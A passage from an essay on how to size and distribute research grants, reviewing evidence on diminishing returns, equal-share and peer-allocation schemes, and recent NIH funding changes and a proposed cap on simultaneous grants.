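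The count also leaves out a large project's papers if the lead researcher is not an author. The decline after the largest grants is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing the same people before and after. But panels tend to give the largest grants to people who have just had unusual success, so we would expect some decline even if the money helped.

### What the studies show together

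For *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92 in detail. Of the 19 studies that compared grant size with performance, 17 found that performance was worse with larger grants, was unrelated to grant size, or rose more slowly or stopped rising above some amount. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better performance but did not test whether the benefit diminished.

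The count of 17 out of 19 combines findings that extra money had no effect with findings of diminishing returns. If extra money has no effect, the funder should reduce the grant, but if returns diminish, the right size depends on what the money could do elsewhere. The amount at which returns began to fall also varied widely, up to about $4.5 million per project in one study of mental health research. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that the best size depends on the field and country.

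The review included 24 studies that measured performance, and none assigned money at random. Twenty-two relied on existing records and two on surveys, and ten of the 24 used only simple correlations. Nearly all measured output by papers, citations or the standing of journals. There is therefore fairly good evidence that very large grants produce fewer ordinary papers per dollar, but the evidence on breakthroughs is much weaker. Fortin and Currie's comparison of best papers comes closest to measuring breakthroughs, but a sample of 374 researchers would contain few, if any.

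### The case for concentration

Some research is impossible without large sums. If a funder divides the money for a telescope among ten separate groups, none of them can afford to build one. But many scientists can use the same telescope, so they don't each need a grant large enough to build it. A funder can concentrate money on shared equipment and still spread its grants widely.

Another argument is that research groups need a critical mass. Scientists in a large group can share skills, notice each other's mistakes and build on unpublished results. Physics Today's *Risky business* (2014) notes that the biologist Sydney Brenner began in a small group at Cambridge that grew into the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, and that 11 of the laboratory's members have won Nobel Prizes. Good working conditions, careful hiring or both could explain this record. The critical mass may also be quite small,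 since several of the studies reviewed by Aagaard and colleagues favour groups of about five to eight people. In larger groups, the leader may have little time for science.

Funding a researcher for a long time is different from giving them a large grant. Frederick Sanger won two Nobel Prizes in chemistry, but Brenner pointed out that he published little of importance between his work on insulin in 1952 and a paper on RNA in 1967, then had another long gap until he sequenced DNA in 1977. Brenner thought a modern committee would have called him unproductive and ended his funding, which was modest. Sanger's career supports the case for patience, but it doesn't show that he needed more money than his colleagues. It also doesn't show how many people with similar gaps never produced anything important.

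*Science funding should go to people, not projects* (Crossley, 2015) reports that the biologist Ronald Germain favoured giving the people with the best CVs five to seven years of support, followed by a review. He argued that panels agree more about people than about projects, and that applicants for project grants fill their proposals with results they already have. The results for Howard Hughes investigators support his proposal better than any study of grant size does, although a funder might get much of the same benefit by lengthening ordinary grants.

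Donald Braben and the physicist Lee Smolin make a narrower case for concentration. They believe very few people at any time are ready to overturn the foundations of a subject, and that ordinary peer review tends to reject them. Nintil quotes Braben's assumption that about 300 people did such work in the twentieth century, and Smolin's estimate that about two dozen theorists were pursuing independent approaches to quantum gravity and quantum theory.

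If Smolin is right, supporting these people would cost little. At $300,000 a year each, 24 theorists would need about $7 million a year. Even if only one in ten of the people funded was the right choice, the total would be $72 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $35.2 billion that the NIH awarded to outside researchers in fiscal year 2026. This supports a small special programme but gives no reason to concentrate the rest of the budget. Braben also thought that almost every serious researcher is capable of a great discovery at some point. If so, a permanent elite would be the wrong group to fund, because the people ready to take the risk would keep changing.

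### Equal shares

A funder could avoid choosing by giving every qualified researcher the same amount. In 2017, the philosophers Krist Vaesen and Joel Katzav tested the usual objection, that the shares would be too small to be useful. They calculated that if the governments of the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States split their competitive research funding equally, researchers could, on average, keep employing as many PhD students and postdocs as before and still have money for travel and equipment.

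Equal shares would also save time spent writing and reviewing proposals. Fortin and Currie cite Gordon and Poulin's argument that, given the cost of reviewing in Canada, giving every qualified researcher a basic grant could be cheaper.

Researchers' needs differ widely, so an equal share might give a mathematician more than she could spend and leave a biologist unable to afford to keep mice. Paying more in expensive fields would help, but someone would have to set the rates. Equal shares would also affect whom universities hire. If 100 researchers share $10 million, a university that hires ten more receives about $909,000 for them, mostly at the expense of other institutions. A funder would need strict rules about who qualifies, and those rules would bring back some of the selection it had hoped to avoid.

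Equal shares also ignore evidence about ability, which is a bigger drawback once applicants have built up a record. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that equal treatment might discourage the most productive scientists. It describes a compromise in which one call for proposals splits its budget equally between large and small grants. Letting applicants choose an amount would not work, because nearly all ask for close to the maximum. But under the compromise, the small grants could become harder to win than the large ones if too many people applied for them.

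### Letting scientists pass the money on

In 2014, Johan Bollen and colleagues proposed a system that begins with equal shares but lets scientists adjust them. Everyone receives the same basic amount each year and must give a fixed fraction of all the money they receive to other scientists of their choice. There are no proposals or panels. If the basic amount is B and the fraction is f, the average scientist's total income T settles at

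T = B + fT, so T = B / (1 − f).

If the basic amount is $100,000 and scientists must pass on half of what they receive, the average scientist receives $200,000, passes on $100,000 and keeps $100,000. A scientist who gets no gifts still keeps $50,000. One who gets five times the average in gifts receives $600,000 and keeps $300,000. The system therefore concentrates money on people their colleagues admire, but leaves everyone with something.

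The most obvious danger is that friends will fund each other. If two scientists received average gifts from everyone else and gave each other all the money they had to pass on, each would have an income of $400,000 and keep $200,000, twice as much as they otherwise would. The funder could ban gifts between co-authors or people at the same institution, but longer chains of favours would be harder to detect.

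Fame is a harder problem than cheating because it can distort funding even when everyone is honest. Scientists can give only to people they have heard of, so the system could strengthen the Matthew effect. Karikó might have received little from her colleagues before 2010, when few had noticed her work, but the equal share would have guaranteed her a basic income for research during the years when reviewers rejected her applications. Some of the benefit for unusual work would therefore come from the equal share, and a funder could offer that alone.

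Brenner suggested a version with far fewer people giving out the money. He wanted agencies to set aside about 1% of their budgets for people like himself, whom he called "successful gamblers", to give to bold young researchers. Physics Today raised the concern that these grants might depend too much on whom the gamblers knew.

### How paying up front changed US health grants

The United States has recently changed how many grants it awards, partly because of an accounting rule. The NIH used to pay for most grants one year at a time, but in 2025 the White House required it to pay for many more of them in full upfront. 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Director Conceals the Harmful Consequences of Multiyear Funding Transition*, which criticizes the policy, explains that the same money can pay for one year of four grants or all four years of one grant.

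The Association of American Medical Colleges tracked the results in *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The table's numbers of competitive grants for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the percentage changes in that report.

| Fiscal year | All grants, including yearly continuations | New and renewed grants won in competition | Share of competitive research project grants paid up front |
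|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | about 64,000 | about 16,000 | 10% |
| 2025 | just under 58,500 | about 13,000 | 25% |
| 2026 | about 56,600 | 15,680 | 22% |

The NIH spent its full grant budget in both 2025 and 2026, so lower spending did not cause the fall in awards. The drop was steeper for the R01, the agency's main research grant. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers winning one fell 24%, from 7,720 to 5,885. The success rate fell from 26% to 19% for researchers within ten years of their degree, and from 27% to 20% for established ones. NIH leaders acknowledged that paying for grants up front probably contributed to the fall among early-career researchers, though more people had also applied.

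The first column of the table exaggerates the lasting effect. A four-year grant paid yearly counts as four awards, but one paid up front counts as one, so the total can fall even if the same number of projects is running. The number of competitive grants is a better guide, and it had almost recovered by 2026. Congress had limited the amount the NIH could pay up front in 2026 to the 2025 level.

Much of the harm comes during the change. Suppose an agency has 100 units a year to spend on four-year grants that each cost one unit a year. It can start 25 grants annually. If it begins paying for new grants in full upfront, it still owes 75 units for old ones in the first year, and the remaining 25 will pay for only about six new grants. It can start about 12 in the second year, 19 in the third and 25 again in the fourth. By then it has started about 37 fewer grants than it otherwise would have.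 Researchers who needed money in those three years may have closed their laboratories or stopped applying, and they may not return when the number of new grants recovers.

### The proposed cap on NIH grants

In June 2026, the NIH proposed a more deliberate way to spread its money. NIH's *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026) would limit how many such grants one person can lead at a time. In fiscal year 2025, 10.7% of lead researchers had three or more, and 1.2% had five or more. The agency estimated what different limits would free for other researchers:

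| Maximum number of grants | Money freed | Share of research project funds | Additional grants |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

About a decade earlier, the NIH had proposed a more complex system for limiting support, called the Grant Support Index, according to Cobb's *NIH Seeks Community Input on Proposal to Cap Research Grants* (2026). This time, Cobb reports, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology recommended a cap of three. But NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that about 40% of nearly 3,300 responses opposed the proposed cap, 32% were mixed and 27% supported it. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure what scientists in general think. The NIH had not yet decided what to do when it published them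 in August.

Many respondents objected that a cap counts grants instead of money. Someone with two very large grants could keep both, while someone with four small ones might have to give some up. Researchers could also combine their work into fewer, larger applications, or put a colleague's name on a grant they still controlled. In about 750 responses, people asked the NIH to consider limiting dollars instead. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* agrees with the cap's aims but points out that the studies behind the cap are correlational and measure outcomes such as papers and citations.

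If all grants are the same size and b is 0.6, close to Fortin and Currie's estimates for the best paper in two of their three fields, a researcher who goes from four grants to three loses about 36% of what they would produce with only one (4^0.6 − 3^0.6 ≈ 0.36). Moving that grant to someone without one therefore raises total output if the new recipient would produce more than about 36% of what the original researcher would with a single grant. Many rejected applicants would probably meet this standard, since applicants just below a funding cut-off tend to perform much like those just above it.

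The standard could be harder to meet for exceptional papers. In the Q-model calculations, a scientist two standard deviations above average was about 18 times as likely as an average one to write a paper in the top 0.2%. If holders of four grants had that advantage, giving one of their grants to an average scientist would reduce the expected number of exceptional papers. But the number of grants someone holds also reflects their seniority, field and willingness to apply, so it is a poor measure of Q. The NIH could check by comparing how often people with different numbers of grants write extremely influential papers, after adjusting for their earlier records.

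Meanwhile, 1,648 early-stage researchers received R01s or equivalent grants from the NIH in fiscal year 2026, the most on record and 25% above the ten-year average (NIH, 2026). The agency is also moving towards larger units in one respect, by working with the US National Science Foundation on X-Labs, full-time teams that will pursue ambitious technical goals. It also plans wider use of the R35, a grant that supports a researcher's overall work instead of a single project. If the NIH keeps R35s moderate in size and renews them patiently, they could give more people the kind of long, modest support that Sanger had.
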